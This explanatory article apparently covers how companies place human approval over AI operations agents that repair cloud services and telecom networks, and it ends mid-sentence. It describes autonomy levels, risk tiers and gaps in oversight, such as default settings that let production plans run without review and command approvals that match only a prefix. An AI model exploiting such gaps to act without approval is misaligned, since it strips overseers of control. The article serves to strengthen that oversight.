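# Human approval of high-risk AI actions in industrial operations

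## AI systems that repair and reconfigure running services and plants

An operations agent is an AI system that looks after a running service or plant. It reads measurements and logs, works out what has gone wrong, and chooses and carries out actions through software tools, such as restarting a program, moving traffic to another data centre or changing a setting. A system that only answers questions about the service is not an operations agent. Most experience with these agents so far comes from cloud services and telephone networks, but the same approach extends to operational technology, the computers that monitor or control physical equipment such as valves, breakers and production lines.

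These agents work on production, the live system that customers or physical processes depend on, so a mistake does harm straight away. Organisations therefore require approval for some actions, and the agent stops until a named person accepts or rejects its proposal.

### A payment service slows down

Suppose an online shop's payment service slows down at two in the morning. Earlier that evening, an engineer changed a setting and accidentally removed the size limit on the service's cache, which keeps recent results in memory so the program doesn't have to look them up again. The cache has been growing for hours, and the program now keeps pausing to free memory. Payments take many seconds, and some customers give up. The checkout page also sends each slow request a second time, and the extra traffic slows payments further.

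This is an incident, a period in which a service misses its targets or is in real danger of missing them. The example adapts one from *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in running online services. Their version starts with a faulty software release, and they use it to distinguish three things that people easily confuse under pressure. The slow responses are a symptom, the abandoned orders are the impact, and the faulty release (here, the changed setting) is the cause that somebody can act on.

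The agent on duty can take three actions. It can clear the cache, which frees memory at once but adds some load to the database, and the cache will fill up again by morning. It can roll back the setting to its earlier value, which removes the cause. Or it can restart the database, which cuts off every payment in progress and would not help, because the fault is elsewhere. An agent could still reasonably propose the restart, because the repeated requests make the database look like the faulty part.

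### The operating loop

Whoever handles the incident goes through the same six steps: detect, diagnose, propose, approve, act, verify.

Software did much of the work of detecting failures long before language models. A monitoring program compared response times with a fixed threshold, and a paging system alerted the on-call engineer. Thresholds catch failures that somebody has foreseen. To catch others, Google now uses language models to group complaints from support tickets, forum posts and social media into possible outages, according to *AI in SRE* by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, Google's name for the work of keeping services dependable). Another Google system intercepts an alert and takes about two minutes to add recent changes and similar past incidents before a person sees it.

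On-call engineers used to spend most of the night diagnosing faults. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2025) describes a team at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, that worked with a paging system, a chat channel and an internal wiki of runbooks, which are written instructions for known faults. Diagnosis is difficult because there are many places to look. In *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, Somarouthu (2026), a developer on the Amazon team behind the coding tool Kiro, explains that a drop in availability might come from a shortage of capacity, a fraud attack, a bad release or a badly tuned alarm, and that the evidence for each is in a different log with its own query language. When an alarm went off at 2:33 one Sunday morning, the team's agent posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35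 seconds later that ruled out the competing explanations and recommended a next action. Nearly all of the agent's tool calls (96.9%) only read data.

An AI system can give a fluent diagnosis that is wrong. Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at Anthropic, says in the talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?* that AI is superhuman at reading logs but still struggles to tell causes from correlations. This is hard for anybody when services call one another, because the worst-affected component often looks more like the cause than the one that actually failed first, as with the busy database in the payment example.

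Before agents, proposing a fix was rarely a separate step. The engineer who had found the fault knew the fix, or looked it up in the runbook, and typed it in. An agent has to write the fix down. AWS's Ops Agent lists the exact operation, the resource it will act on and the steps for undoing it, and runs nothing until a person approves. For the payment service, it might propose restoring the cache limit to yesterday's value and list removing the limit again as the undo step.

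When an AI system proposes a repair, the person approving it judges reasons that a machine has assembled, often within minutes of waking up. Previously, an on-call engineer making an urgent repair mostly approved their own idea, after spending an hour building up the reasons for it. In Somarouthu's case, the engineer read the finished brief, weighed the decision it called for and typed one sentence. Engineers call this arrangement "human in the loop", meaning that a person must approve an action before the system takes it. With a "human on the loop", the system acts while a person watches and can intervene. One organisation can use both, as Google does with an agent that repairs minor incidents by itself and asks for approval before critical operations.

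Little published research covers the fifth step, acting. Zhao and colleagues audited 22 systems built on language models and classed each by what it did when its makers evaluated it. Fourteen gave advice to a person who did everything else. Six chose their own queries but could only read. Two could make changes within narrow limits, but no one tested either in a controlled production comparison that measured recovery and side effects. Commercial products have gone further than the literature. The AWS agent carries out the plan once a person has approved it, and Microsoft lets each team choose how far its operations agent can go, from making recommendations to responding automatically within set limits.

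Engineers used to verify a repair by watching graphs until they were satisfied. Agents now do this too, and the hard part is deciding what to watch. If an agent clears a full cache, response times recover within minutes. An agent that checks only response times will then close the incident while the cache starts filling again. Zhao and colleagues also want the queues of waiting requests to return to an acceptable level before anyone calls the service recovered. That is a better test, though it would still miss a cache that takes hours to fill.

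Engineers judge the whole loop by its time to mitigate, the time from the start of an incident until its harm to users stops. Full repair can take much longer, since clearing the cache stops the harm for the night without fixing the fault. Faster diagnosis shortens the time to mitigate only modestly. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that in a controlled comparison at Google, the mean time to mitigate was 10% lower for incidents with an AI-written hypothesis about the cause than for those without one. They report a larger reduction, about 44%, from dashboards that gather the evidence and let the engineer start the fix from the same screen. That figure applies only to incidents the dashboards cover, and they do not describe the comparison behind it.

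D'Antonio and Xie's agent, built on a model that is now old, posted its first comment on a ticket after a median of 36 seconds. Over 17 weeks and 232 tickets, the weekly average time to resolve tickets from automatic alarms fluctuated between under one day and almost 13 days, with no lasting decline. These figures cannot settle whether the agent helped, because the study had no comparison group and tickets often stay open for follow-up work long after customers stop being affected. They do suggest that the first diagnosis takes up little of an incident's total duration when a machine writes it.

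### Repairs and planned changes

Clearing the cache and rolling back the setting are both fault repairs, actions meant to end or reduce a failure in progress. Waiting for approval is also a decision that causes harm, because more customers abandon their orders while the approver reads the proposal.

A configuration change alters the settings of a running system, and it is usually planned and can usually wait. When the engineer removed the cache limit that evening, a colleague could have taken until the next morning to review the change without any customer noticing the delay, and might have spotted the missing limit. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* relies on this ability to wait. It recommends that engineers release nonemergency changes in stages, to a small fraction of traffic at a time, and that a system receiving doubtful new settings keep using the old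 ones until a person approves. This works because the old settings still work, whereas a service that is already failing has no safe state to keep running in while it waits for approval.

The circumstances distinguish the two better than the type of command does. Rolling back the cache setting at two in the morning is technically a configuration change. So were the roughly 30,000 antenna adjustments that T-Mobile's autonomous network made during a winter storm in January 2026 to keep customers connected. Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks* attributes that figure to the company's technology chief. None of these changes could have waited for a weekly meeting, but a company that required approval for everything labelled "configuration" would have held up all of them.

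Planned changes also differ in how long a mistake lasts. *Managing Deployments in the Age of the Microservice* (Schaevitz, 2017), a talk by a Google engineer, gives rough recovery times: minutes for settings that can change while a program runs, hours for fixed settings and new server software, and days for software on the customer's side. A slow review is easier to justify where a mistake would last for days.

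Research does not yet show that planned changes are easier for an agent than urgent work, even though they allow more time. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey that covers both networks and cloud services, finds comparatively strong evidence for diagnosis and much less complete evidence for configuration changes. Part of the reason is that an operator must work out the right new settings and then move a live network to them without breaking it.

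### How organisations controlled changes before AI

Engineers have long considered changes the most likely cause of failures. Hilton (2017), a reliability engineer at Google, wrote that new software releases are among the most common causes of outages and that the company's reliability engineers assume every release may contain a bug. Google found that changes to live systems account for roughly 70% of outages, according to Ilmo's *My notes on the SRE book*, which takes the figure from the company's handbook.

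Companies traditionally guard against harmful changes with an administrative process. An engineer opens a change ticket, which records what will change, why, when, and how to reverse it. A second person, or a committee at larger companies, approves the ticket. Staff then make the change during an agreed maintenance window, often at night or at a weekend, when few customers would notice a failure and someone is ready to reverse the change. Urgent repairs usually go through a shorter process, and staff complete the paperwork afterwards.

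All of this assumes that changes arrive about as fast as people can write them, but AI has removed that limit. Malesevic and Heiser write in *AI in SRE*, a shorter companion to the Google paper, that code-generating AI lets developers deliver orders of magnitude more code, which creates more chances to introduce faults. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe engineering organisations that aim to quadruple their number of code changes. At that volume, the researchers expect line-by-line review to tire reviewers until they approve changes without reading them.

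Faster reviews help, but total review time can still rise if the number of changes grows. At the Indonesian operator Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, AI tools cut the time for validating a change request from 20 minutes to 10, according to TM Forum's *Level 4 autonomy starts with showing the value*. A team that achieved the same saving while its changes quadrupled would still spend twice as many hours on validation as before. Some companies also automate part of the review. According to an account published by AWS, the online broker Deriv has an agent that labels every proposed code change "safe", "caution" or "block" within minutes, where the review used to take hours and sometimes a day. Companies that use such labels have to decide whether a person still reads the changes marked safe.

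Maintenance windows have a similar problem. Staff can fit only a limited number of changes into a two-hour window if they make them one at a time, but if they make many together, it is hard to trace a failure to a particular change.

Rollback gets harder too. Suppose the payment company's engineers and coding agents released forty other changes between the faulty setting and the alarm. Returning the whole service to its early-evening state would fix the slowdown but might also remove a security fix released at ten o'clock. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call this the "Intervening Pull Request Problem" (a pull request is a proposed code change). They propose switching off only the faulty feature or having AI write a small targeted patch. Both options keep the good changes, but a patch gives somebody another machine-made change to check during the incident.

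### How widely operations agents are in use

Operators' own accounts from 2026 suggest that agents now handle large numbers of incidents, although the companies count them in ways that favor their products. In March, Microsoft reported that it had more than 1,300 agents working on its own services and that they had "mitigated" 35,000 incidents. By late August, according to Microsoft's *Try Azure SRE Agent with no always-on charges* (2026), the agent covered more than 3,000 internal services and had "processed" over 1.5 million incidents, resolving up to 50% of them without human intervention. Much of this fortyfold rise in five months probably comes from the change from "mitigated" to "processed", since an agent can process an incident without resolving it. The 50% figure is also a maximum, so the average may be lower.

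AWS, again on a page promoting its own product, gives a more useful breakdown from Amazon's advertising business. Across nine teams in April and May 2026, an agent produced a diagnosis for an average of 86% of tickets. Investigation time fell by 58% and time to resolution by 33%. The smaller drop in time to resolution is consistent with the agent speeding up diagnosis while much of the deciding and repairing took as long as before.

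Telecom companies grade their autonomy from Level 0, fully manual, to Level 5, fully autonomous. Fierce Network reported on a survey of 80 companies by the industry association TM Forum, in which 21% of respondents in 2026 put their company at Level 3 or above, up from 19% a year earlier. TM Forum places most operators between Levels 2 and 3. The same article cites a study by the consultancy Accenture that put 79% of operators at Level 0 or 1. These estimates conflict, and TM Forum concedes that its grading tool is too subjective. Autonomy also varies widely between companies. Indosat's system, for example, resolves nearly 40% of alarms and incidents in its live network without human involvement.

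Any organisation that lets an agent act has to decide in advance where the agent must stop for human approval, which actions count as high-risk, and how much speed to give up for supervision. The payment company, for example, has to decide whether the agent may clear the cache overnight without approval, whether it may ever restart the database that way, and how many minutes of failing payments to accept while waiting for an engineer to approve an action.

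## Where the human approval step is placed

A company can require a person's approval before each action, before a whole plan, or for a class of actions before any of them comes up. It can also let the agent act and have someone review the result. The choice determines what the person knows when deciding and how much can go wrong afterwards. Companies often use several of these options for one agent.

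### Approving an action or a plan

When approval covers a single action, the person sees one command and the reasons for it. Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations*, part of the documentation for its Azure SRE Agent, describes a case similar to the slow payment service. At 3:47 a.m., an alert reports high memory use on a production service. The agent finds that memory use has been climbing since 1:30 and has reached 94%, that there were no recent deployments, and that a restart fixed a similar problem in January. It posts this evidence and proposes a restart, with buttons to approve or deny it. Once someone approves, the agent restarts the service, and memory use falls to 42%.

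If the payment agent posted the same message, every line could be true and still mislead the engineer. A check for recent deployments may cover only new software and so miss the changed setting that slowed down the payment service. Restarting the payment program would empty its cache, so each earlier restart would have fixed the problem until the cache filled up again.

The system also keeps changing while the request waits. Suppose the agent proposes the restart at 2:10 and the engineer approves it at 2:30. In between, a colleague takes the other copies of the program out of service to inspect them, so the restart stops the only copy still accepting payments. The engineer's decision would have been reasonable at 2:10. The company could reduce this risk by letting requests expire after a few minutes, or by having the agent check the system again just before it acts.

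Approving actions one at a time can also hide an underlying problem. An engineer could correctly approve clearing the cache four nights in a row without ever looking at the setting that lets it fill up.

A plan shows the engineer more. For the payment service, it might list clearing the cache, restoring the size limit and watching memory for six hours, with an undo step for each change. The engineer can see that the first step only delays the problem and the second removes its cause. But the later steps depend on a forecast of what the earlier ones will do. If the database starts to fail because clearing the cache sends it too many queries, the rest of the plan may no longer make sense, even though the engineer has already approved it.

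Google's AI Operator, an agent that is the first to respond to alerts, waits for a set period after a repair. If the incident is still going on, it investigates again and forms a new strategy. Papapanagiotou and colleagues say that a person must accept the agent's suggestions for critical operations, so a second attempt at such an operation would need a second approval.

A plan can also hide disagreement among the agents that contributed to it. NGMN's *Network Automation and Autonomy Phase III* (2026), from an alliance of mobile operators, describes a fault that one agent attributes to the radio network and another to the core network, the central systems that connect calls and data. Their repairs may conflict, and a supervising agent then chooses between them. A person approving the resulting plan would see only one diagnosis unless the approval request also recorded the agents' disagreement.

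### Approving in advance and reviewing afterwards

A company can also approve a class of actions before any incident happens. The person then reviews a rule rather than each action. For example, the payment company might allow its agent to clear the cache up to twice a night without asking. In Fierce Network's *AI agents raise new control questions for telecom networks*, a Samsung engineer describes an operator letting an agent restart one network function, or change one network slice (a virtual network that shares equipment with others), to limit the effects of a bad repair.

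In the same article, Nokia's Oguz Sunay argues that human judgment is most valuable in setting policy and approving what agents may do, and less valuable in each routine decision. Nokia sells network automation, so it benefits if customers agree. Still, several people can spend an afternoon reviewing a rule, which is more scrutiny than one person woken at two in the morning can give a request in a few minutes.

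A useful approval rule has to cover the circumstances as well as the command, because the same command can be riskier at some times than at others. Papapanagiotou and colleagues give the example of draining a cell, which means moving traffic away from a group of machines. This may be low-risk on a normal day and high-risk when the whole region is at its busiest. Similarly, the database can probably absorb the extra queries from clearing the payment cache at two in the morning, but perhaps not on the busiest shopping day of the year.

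With review after the fact, a person reads a report of what the agent has already done. In the very short sample report in Microsoft's *Run Modes*, the agent found a service running slowly and restarted it, and memory use is back to normal. At the payment company, an engineer might read at nine in the morning that the agent cleared the cache at 2:05 and that response times recovered. By then the cache may be full again. If the agent had restarted the database instead, the review could identify which payments the restart cut off but could not restore them.

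Late review therefore suits actions whose mistakes do little harm or are easy to reverse, and it needs a good record. Microsoft's agent logs the exact operation, the time, the diagnosis that led to it, and whether a later check found that it had worked. Pearce (2026) writes in *Autonomous networks are one thing* that a defining question for telecom operators is how much autonomy they can safely give an agent if they can't prove what it did, why, and whether it stayed within its limits.

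Advance approval and later review work best together. If the payment company's engineers see in a later review that the agent has cleared the cache every night for a week, they have a reason to look for the cause and reconsider the rule.

### Google's five autonomy levels

Papapanagiotou and colleagues grade autonomy by dividing operations work into five jobs and stating whether people or software do each one.

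| Level | Monitor | Investigate | Approve | Carry out | Direct a multi-step repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Software | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| L1, assisted | Software | Software | Person | Person | Person |
| L2, partial | Software | Software | Person | Software | Person |
| L3, high | Software | Software | Software | Software | Person |
| L4, full | Software | Software | Software | Software | Software |

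Google's table labels the approval column "Mitigate", while the surrounding prose uses "Approve" or "Approval". Anyone who reads only the table could think "Mitigate: Human" at L2 means that a person performs the repair. According to the prose, the person approves the plan and the software carries it out. The last column is also named differently, as "Self Direct" in the table and "Multi-Step Resolution" in the prose.

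The payment incident would go differently at each level. At L0, an alarm goes off and the engineer does everything else. At L1, the agent reports that somebody removed the cache limit, and the engineer decides what to do and types in the commands. At L2, the agent prepares the rollback and runs it once the engineer approves.

At L3, the agent acts without approval, but only in specific, well-defined scenarios. It could clear the cache if the company had listed that as a permitted repair. Google says that people "often" receive a notification at this level, so they may not always hear about a repair at the time. People still handle unfamiliar incidents that need several steps. An L4 agent would handle those too. It might clear the cache, notice memory rising again, trace the rise to the missing limit, restore that limit, and monitor the service until it was stable. It could also try another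 repair if the first had no effect, or reverse one that made things worse.

Google uses L2 both as a temporary stage while engineers learn to trust an agent and as a fallback when an action fails a safety check. Google's execution gateway, a separate program that checks every action an agent tries to take in production, can lower a request from L3 to L2 and send it to a person if the risk looks too high. A command that ran unattended in the morning might therefore need approval that evening.

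AI Operator currently runs at L2 for critical operations and L3 for minor incidents. It has run on thousands of incidents, but Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't report how many it repaired without approval.

The dividing line is also not entirely clear, because "critical" describes an operation and "minor" describes an incident. Restarting a database during a minor incident would fall under both rules. The researchers don't explain which rule takes priority, although the gateway's treatment of risky requests suggests that a person would decide. Clearing a cache, which is a small action, would fall under neither rule during a serious payment failure.

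Engineers can also intervene before AI Operator proposes anything. Its screen shows each step of the investigation, and the engineer on call can comment or redirect it. If the agent can't find the cause, or the case falls outside its limits, it hands the incident to a person along with everything it has found.

### Rules for triggers and rules for actions

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent has two modes. In Review mode, it proposes an action and waits for human approval, and in Autonomous mode, it acts and then reports what it did. Teams choose a mode for each scheduled task and each incident response plan, which determines how the agent responds to a particular kind of incident.

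Setting a plan to Autonomous gives approval in advance, but for a trigger rather than a particular action. If the payment company chose this setting for its slow-payments plan, it would approve clearing the cache, rolling back the setting and restarting the database all at once. To treat these actions differently, the company could limit the agent's permissions or write policies that allow, deny or require approval for individual tools. The agent also refuses all delete commands, but this would not stop it from restarting the database, because a restart deletes nothing.

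In Review mode, the Approve and Deny buttons appear only for operations on Azure infrastructure, such as restarting or resizing a service. The agent can still send emails, post to Microsoft Teams and query outside data sources without approval. At the payment company, it could tell every engineer that the database had failed before anyone had checked the diagnosis.

In Microsoft's 3:47 a.m. example, the agent acknowledges the alert in the paging system before it investigates. Acknowledging an alert normally stops the system from calling the next engineer, so an action that needs no approval could affect whether an approver wakes up. In Review mode, the restart waits until someone clicks the button, although Microsoft says the agent handles everything "while you sleep".

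Only users with the agent's administrator role can approve an action. They need to check the button's label before clicking, because it changes from "Approve action" to "Grant permissions" when the agent lacks permission for a command. Clicking "Grant permissions" approves the repair and makes the agent run the command with the administrator's own credentials.

Microsoft sets new agents to Review by default, but it sets new incident response plans and scheduled tasks to Autonomous. The agent's mode applies only when a plan or task has no mode of its own. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents and security alerts, and Autonomous for test systems, daily health checks and cost reports. A team that sees "Review" in the agent's settings could easily miss that a production response plan left on its default setting will run as Autonomous, contrary to Microsoft's recommendation.

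Permissions reduce the danger at first, because a new agent can only read and an autonomous plan can't restart anything until somebody grants it more access. Once the payment company has granted that access for one useful repair, the mode of each plan matters a great deal. Scheduled tasks need similar care. Ordinary users can't use the programming interface to create a task with more freedom than the agent's own mode allows, but this is checked only when the task is created, so tightening the agent's mode later would leave existing autonomous tasks unchanged.

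Amazon's guidance starts from the action. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* divides actions into three tiers according to their impact and reversibility:

- Autonomous actions are low-risk and reversible, and the agent simply carries them out.
- Notify actions carry medium risk. The agent proceeds, and an operator knows about it.
- Approve actions are high-risk or irreversible, and the agent waits for a person's explicit approval.

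The payment company could reasonably let its agent clear the cache autonomously, roll back the setting while notifying an engineer, and restart the database only after approval, since the restart is irreversible. Each repair would then have its own level of oversight, instead of one Autonomous setting covering every repair for slow payments.

The tiers would also require approval for some actions that Microsoft's Review mode allows without it. An email to thousands of customers can't be reliably recalled, so on a strict reading of Amazon's rule it needs approval even if the risk is low. A company that read the rule this way would get many requests to approve harmless messages, and would probably want to approve routine messages as a class.

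AWS does not specify whether the notify tier alerts an engineer before or after an action. A company using this tier should decide that for each kind of action, because an engineer who hears about a rollback even a minute after it happens can reverse it but no longer stop it.

For actions that need approval, AWS recommends showing the reviewer the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, an assessment of the impact and a history of the agent's past actions. With the payment service, the history would show that the agent had already cleared the cache three times that week. AWS also wants software to filter out proposals that break company policy, so that people spend their time on the unclear cases.

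AWS warns that an agent can wait indefinitely if the reviewer is away. It recommends a time limit, after which the request goes to a second reviewer or the system uses a safe default. Keeping the old settings works as a default for planned changes but not when payments are failing, so the company would have to choose another fallback in advance, perhaps clearing the cache while continuing to try to reach an engineer.

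### Autonomy levels in telecom networks

TM Forum's *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024) defines the telecom industry's Levels 0 to 5 by five activities, which differ from Google's.

| Activity | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | People | Shared | System | System | System | System |
| Awareness | People | Shared | Shared | System | System | System |
| Analysis | People | People | Shared | Shared | System | System |
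| Decision | People | People | People | Shared | System | System |
| Intent | People | People | People | People | Shared | System |

Awareness means knowing the state of the network, and intent means setting the goal, such as a maximum delay for a hospital's connection. The table has no row for approval, so it falls under decision. People make the decisions up to Level 2, share them with the system at Level 3 and leave them to the system at Level 4.

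Google's scale automates investigation at L1, before software carries out any repair, while TM Forum's automates execution first and analysis much later. TM Forum developed its levels in 2019, when network automation largely meant scripts that followed fixed rules and could execute a command without diagnosing the fault. Agents built on language models often produce useful diagnoses but aren't permitted to act. Such an agent is at L1 on Google's scale but doesn't clearly fit any one level on TM Forum's, where its analysis might be Level 4 and its execution Level 0.

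Level numbers also differ between scales. An agent that diagnoses a fault, prepares the repair and waits for approval is at Google's L2. On the telecom scale, NGMN describes a Level 4-capable system as "effectively L3" when it runs under human supervision. The French operator Orange describes its path without numbered levels. RCR Wireless News' *The Agentic Network* (2026) reports that Orange's systems progress from assisting people to recommending actions, then to acting within defined boundaries, and eventually to coordinating operations across different parts of the network. At the third stage, a person no longer approves every action.

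Even a Level 4 network can keep some approval steps. For fault management at that level, TM Forum's target is to automatically repair every fault that operators can fix remotely, with manual review for "certain ones" that the blueprint doesn't specify. If a technician has to visit the site, the system diagnoses the fault and recommends a repair. The blueprint's target is to automate at least 90% of the types of case within the scenario. NGMN's version of Level 4 also allows for a person in or on the loop during high-risk repair steps. It mentions an extra human approval or an automated certification as possible safeguards for critical changes, so a person isn't necessarily required even for those.

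A Level 4 rating also covers only one scenario, meaning one kind of work in one part of a network. *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* (Telecoms Tech News, 2026) gives the example of NBN Co, an Australian broadband company that earned the rating for maintaining service quality on its fixed wireless network. Its system deals with weather that bends radio signals. It can find the cause of a problem, apply a fix and undo that fix without human help in what the supplier, Ericsson, calls the standard operational flow. People may still have to handle anything outside that flow. The article also cites research by the firm TeckNexus on 50 operators, none of which had removed the human reviewer from handling exceptions.

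The autonomy levels that operators claim are a poor guide to how often a person approves something. In Fierce Network's *How automated are operator networks today* (2026), executives at Blue Planet, a supplier of automation software, say that operators exaggerate. One describes a very large North American carrier that privately rates itself between Levels 1 and 2, while operators in general claim to be between 3 and 4. Another argues that automating a single function shouldn't count as Level 4. TM Forum's rules do allow a rating for one scenario, but he is right that readers can infer little about the rest of the network from it. He also thinks operators have to establish trust again for agents that generate new configurations, because earlier systems could be tested over a long period and the new ones can invent things.

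### Network changes that still need a person

In telecoms, agents still mostly diagnose and recommend. In November 2026, Pearce described letting agents act without human intervention as a longer-term ambition. At NTT DOCOMO, a Japanese mobile operator, agents use data from more than a million devices to find likely points of failure and recommend actions to maintenance engineers. NTT DOCOMO says this has cut response times for complex failures by more than half. In a diagram in NTT DOCOMO's *AI Centric Network*, the agent gathers and analyses the data, and a second-tier human operator then appears to choose the action and control the equipment. If so, DOCOMO gained most of this speed without removing the approval step.

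New software is one kind of change that operators still hold for human approval. In TM Forum's *AI-Native networks and autonomous cores* (2026), a sponsored account of two industry panels, an unnamed speaker says engineers make the final check before deployments or patches are released. A faulty patch to the core network can affect customers across the country, and a Huawei executive on the panels made a similar point about how widely core failures spread.

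The Australian telecom operator Telstra decides where to keep humans involved based on the kind of judgment a task requires. Regan Ireland, a Telstra executive, says in Fierce Network's *Telstra says network automation is something telcos 'have to earn'* that the company automates low-risk, repeatable tasks first. He expects that policy, complicated exceptions and difficult trade-offs will always have a human in the loop. He wants to remove the manual work around those decisions, such as handovers between teams and repeated checks. Ireland works on products and pre-sales, so his account is better evidence of the company's policy than of what its engineers do in practice.

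TM Forum's *The agentic era of telco AIOps* gives a more concrete list of what operators reserve for approval: major network changes, security-sensitive tasks and situations that are new to the system. For example, an AI system might propose a network upgrade with an analysis of its effects, and a manager would approve it. High-risk changes to firewall rules, which control what traffic may enter a network, go to the compliance team.

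Other changes are already moving away from human approval of each change. Optus, Telstra's competitor, has tested a system that detects a failed mobile site and immediately adjusts the neighbouring cells to cover the gap. TelcoNews Australia reports that the company plans to introduce it over six to twelve months, for both planned and unplanned outages. These are urgent configuration changes, like T-Mobile's antenna adjustments during the winter storm. SoftBank is building agents that try settings for distributing users across frequency bands in a test environment and apply only those the tests confirm are safe. Its published account does not mention a person approving each change, so testing may replace part of the human review.

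Telecom operators generally automate planned changes much less than repairs. Bain's *Is your telco winning the race to autonomous networks* analyses scores that 45 operators gave themselves on TM Forum's scale. Fault management averaged 2.7, while network change management, which includes upgrades and adjustments to equipment settings, averaged only 1.9. At Level 2 on that scale, people still make the decisions. Caution may explain part of the gap, but Bain mainly blames old support systems, equipment from several suppliers and data kept separately by different departments. Many operators probably have a person approve configuration changes because they have not yet automated the surrounding work. Once they had, they would need to decide again where approval belongs.

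NGMN wants engineers to have screens where they can approve an agent's decisions, intervene in unusual situations and state what they want the network to achieve. It says many of these screens do not exist yet.

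## How an action is judged high-risk

Dividing actions into tiers, as AWS recommends, helps only if each action is in the right tier. A company can assign tiers in advance with a written list, or have software calculate the risk each time the agent proposes an action. If the payment company rates clearing the cache as high-risk, an engineer loses some sleep reviewing a harmless action, but if it rates a dangerous change as low-risk, the change goes ahead without review and the company may learn of the mistake only when it causes an outage.

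### Lists of permitted actions

*Agentic Self-Healing for Data & AI Pipelines* (Eshun, Murage and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design for agents that repair data pipelines, the chains of scheduled jobs that collect data and prepare it for reports and other programs. Its example policy is a short text file that gives each of four repairs a risk tier and an approval rule.

| Repair | Tier | Rule |
|---|---|---|
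| Retry a failed task | Low | The agent acts alone, at most five times a day per pipeline |
| Reprocess a block of past data | Medium | One person approves, and the agent's confidence in its diagnosis must be at least 0.8 |
| Roll back a software release | Medium | A person approves a proposed code change that reverses the release |
| Change the structure of a table | High | The agent only recommends, and a person makes the change |

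The accompanying text adds production deployments and anything that deletes data to the actions that always need human approval. The agent can choose only from the listed repairs. If none fits, it has to stop and give the engineer a summary of its investigation. This rule protects the company against actions that nobody anticipated when writing the list.

The daily cap is also part of the rating, because retrying a task once does little harm, but a task that fails and restarts all night can overload the systems it reads from.

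Rollbacks are a borderline case on this list. Eshun and colleagues describe a rollback as reversing the code change and then deploying the result, which makes it a production deployment. The policy file puts rollbacks in the medium tier, but the text puts them in the high tier, so a team that adopted the policy would have to choose. Medium seems reasonable when the earlier version ran well recently, but not if the database structure has changed since then and the old version can no longer read it.

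A tier can also reflect how easily someone can check a repair. In one of the paper's examples, another team renames a column in its data, which threatens fourteen downstream data models and two dashboards. The agent's fix is rated medium risk because it is a proposed code change that an engineer can read before accepting. The number of models and dashboards that depend on the column doesn't raise the tier. This rating makes sense only if the engineer reads the change carefully rather than clicking "accept" out of habit. The researchers have not tested their proposed design in a working company, so they have no figures on which happens more often.

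In their survey, Bilal and colleagues sort an agent's tools, rather than its repairs, into those that only read data, those that draft a proposal, and those that carry out a change. An agent with limited power to make changes may use only an approved set of safe tools from the last group. They would let an agent run without supervision only for low-impact actions that software can check thoroughly. The division is easy to apply but coarse. Clearing the payment cache and restarting the database both carry out a change, so the company would still need a way to tell them apart.

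### Singapore's criteria for human approval

Companies that write their own lists need criteria for what goes on them. The fullest official set comes from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), whose guidance covers AI agents in any industry. The June 2026 edition of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) recommends human approval at four kinds of checkpoint:

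- High-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, making final decisions in medicine or law, or doing anything that could create legal liability.
- Irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments.
- Unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's normal work or picking a delivery route twice as long as the median.
- Actions that a user has chosen to reserve, such as purchases above a certain amount.

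A company can list most of these in advance, but not the unusual behaviour, which is suspicious because it differs from what the agent normally does. Reading customer records might be routine for a billing agent, but if the agent that clears the payment cache suddenly asked for the same records, somebody should find out why.

The framework treats risk as a combination of likelihood and impact. An agent is more likely to make a mistake if it plans its own steps, handles complex tasks, reads untrusted material from the web or works alongside many other agents. The impact is greater if the agent can change data as well as read it, if it handles personal information, or if its actions are hard to reverse. IMDA points out that reversing an action can involve more than restoring data, since a contract or a sale creates obligations to other people. The payment company could restore yesterday's order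 records in minutes, but that would not bring back parcels that had already left the warehouse.

In one of the framework's case studies, Dayos, a Singapore company that sells business automation, scored every type of IT help desk request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, including password resets and access requests, went into the lowest tier. The agent handles these with the employee who asked, and a reviewer later audits a sample. Another 30%, such as corrections to the links between accounting systems, need an engineer's approval. The agent may not handle the remaining 10%, which include production deployments, security changes and permission changes.

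Dayos's top tier is stricter than AWS's, which lets the agent carry out a high-risk action once a person approves it. The boundary between Dayos's tiers is less clear, because granting an access request usually means changing somebody's permissions, and the same request could fall into the lowest or highest tier depending on what it is called. The company may separate ordinary access from powerful access, but the case study doesn't mention such a rule. It also describes every action in the lowest tier as reversible, but withdrawing access granted by mistake doesn't undo the disclosure of a salary file that someone has already opened.

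The question about reviewing each step also differs from the others because it concerns the company's staff, not the action. When a type of request is too common for people to check, the company has a reason to look for another safeguard, but the request is no safer.

Another case in IMDA's framework shows that commands that begin the same way can have different effects. Tencent's coding assistant, CodeBuddy, can read files without approval but needs approval to edit them or run a typed command. A developer can permanently approve a command for a project, such as one that downloads documentation from a website. If a later command begins the same way but also writes a file to the computer, CodeBuddy can require new approval. Tencent needs this check because a single command can contain several actions, and a list that matches only the beginning would let the rest run without approval.

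### Calculating a risk score

Lists give every database restart the same rating, no matter how many services depend on the database. Dai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems*, calculate a separate rating for each proposed repair. A microservice system, like the payment company's, is an application made up of many small programs that call one another. The researchers' software estimates how far each repair's effects would spread, how likely a rollback is to work, and how uncertain its prediction of the outcome is.

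**Blast radius.** The calculation starts with a map of which services depend on which. It measures how strongly each service is connected to the one the agent wants to change, converts that connection into a number between 0 and 1 for how likely the service is to feel the effects, and averages the numbers over all services:

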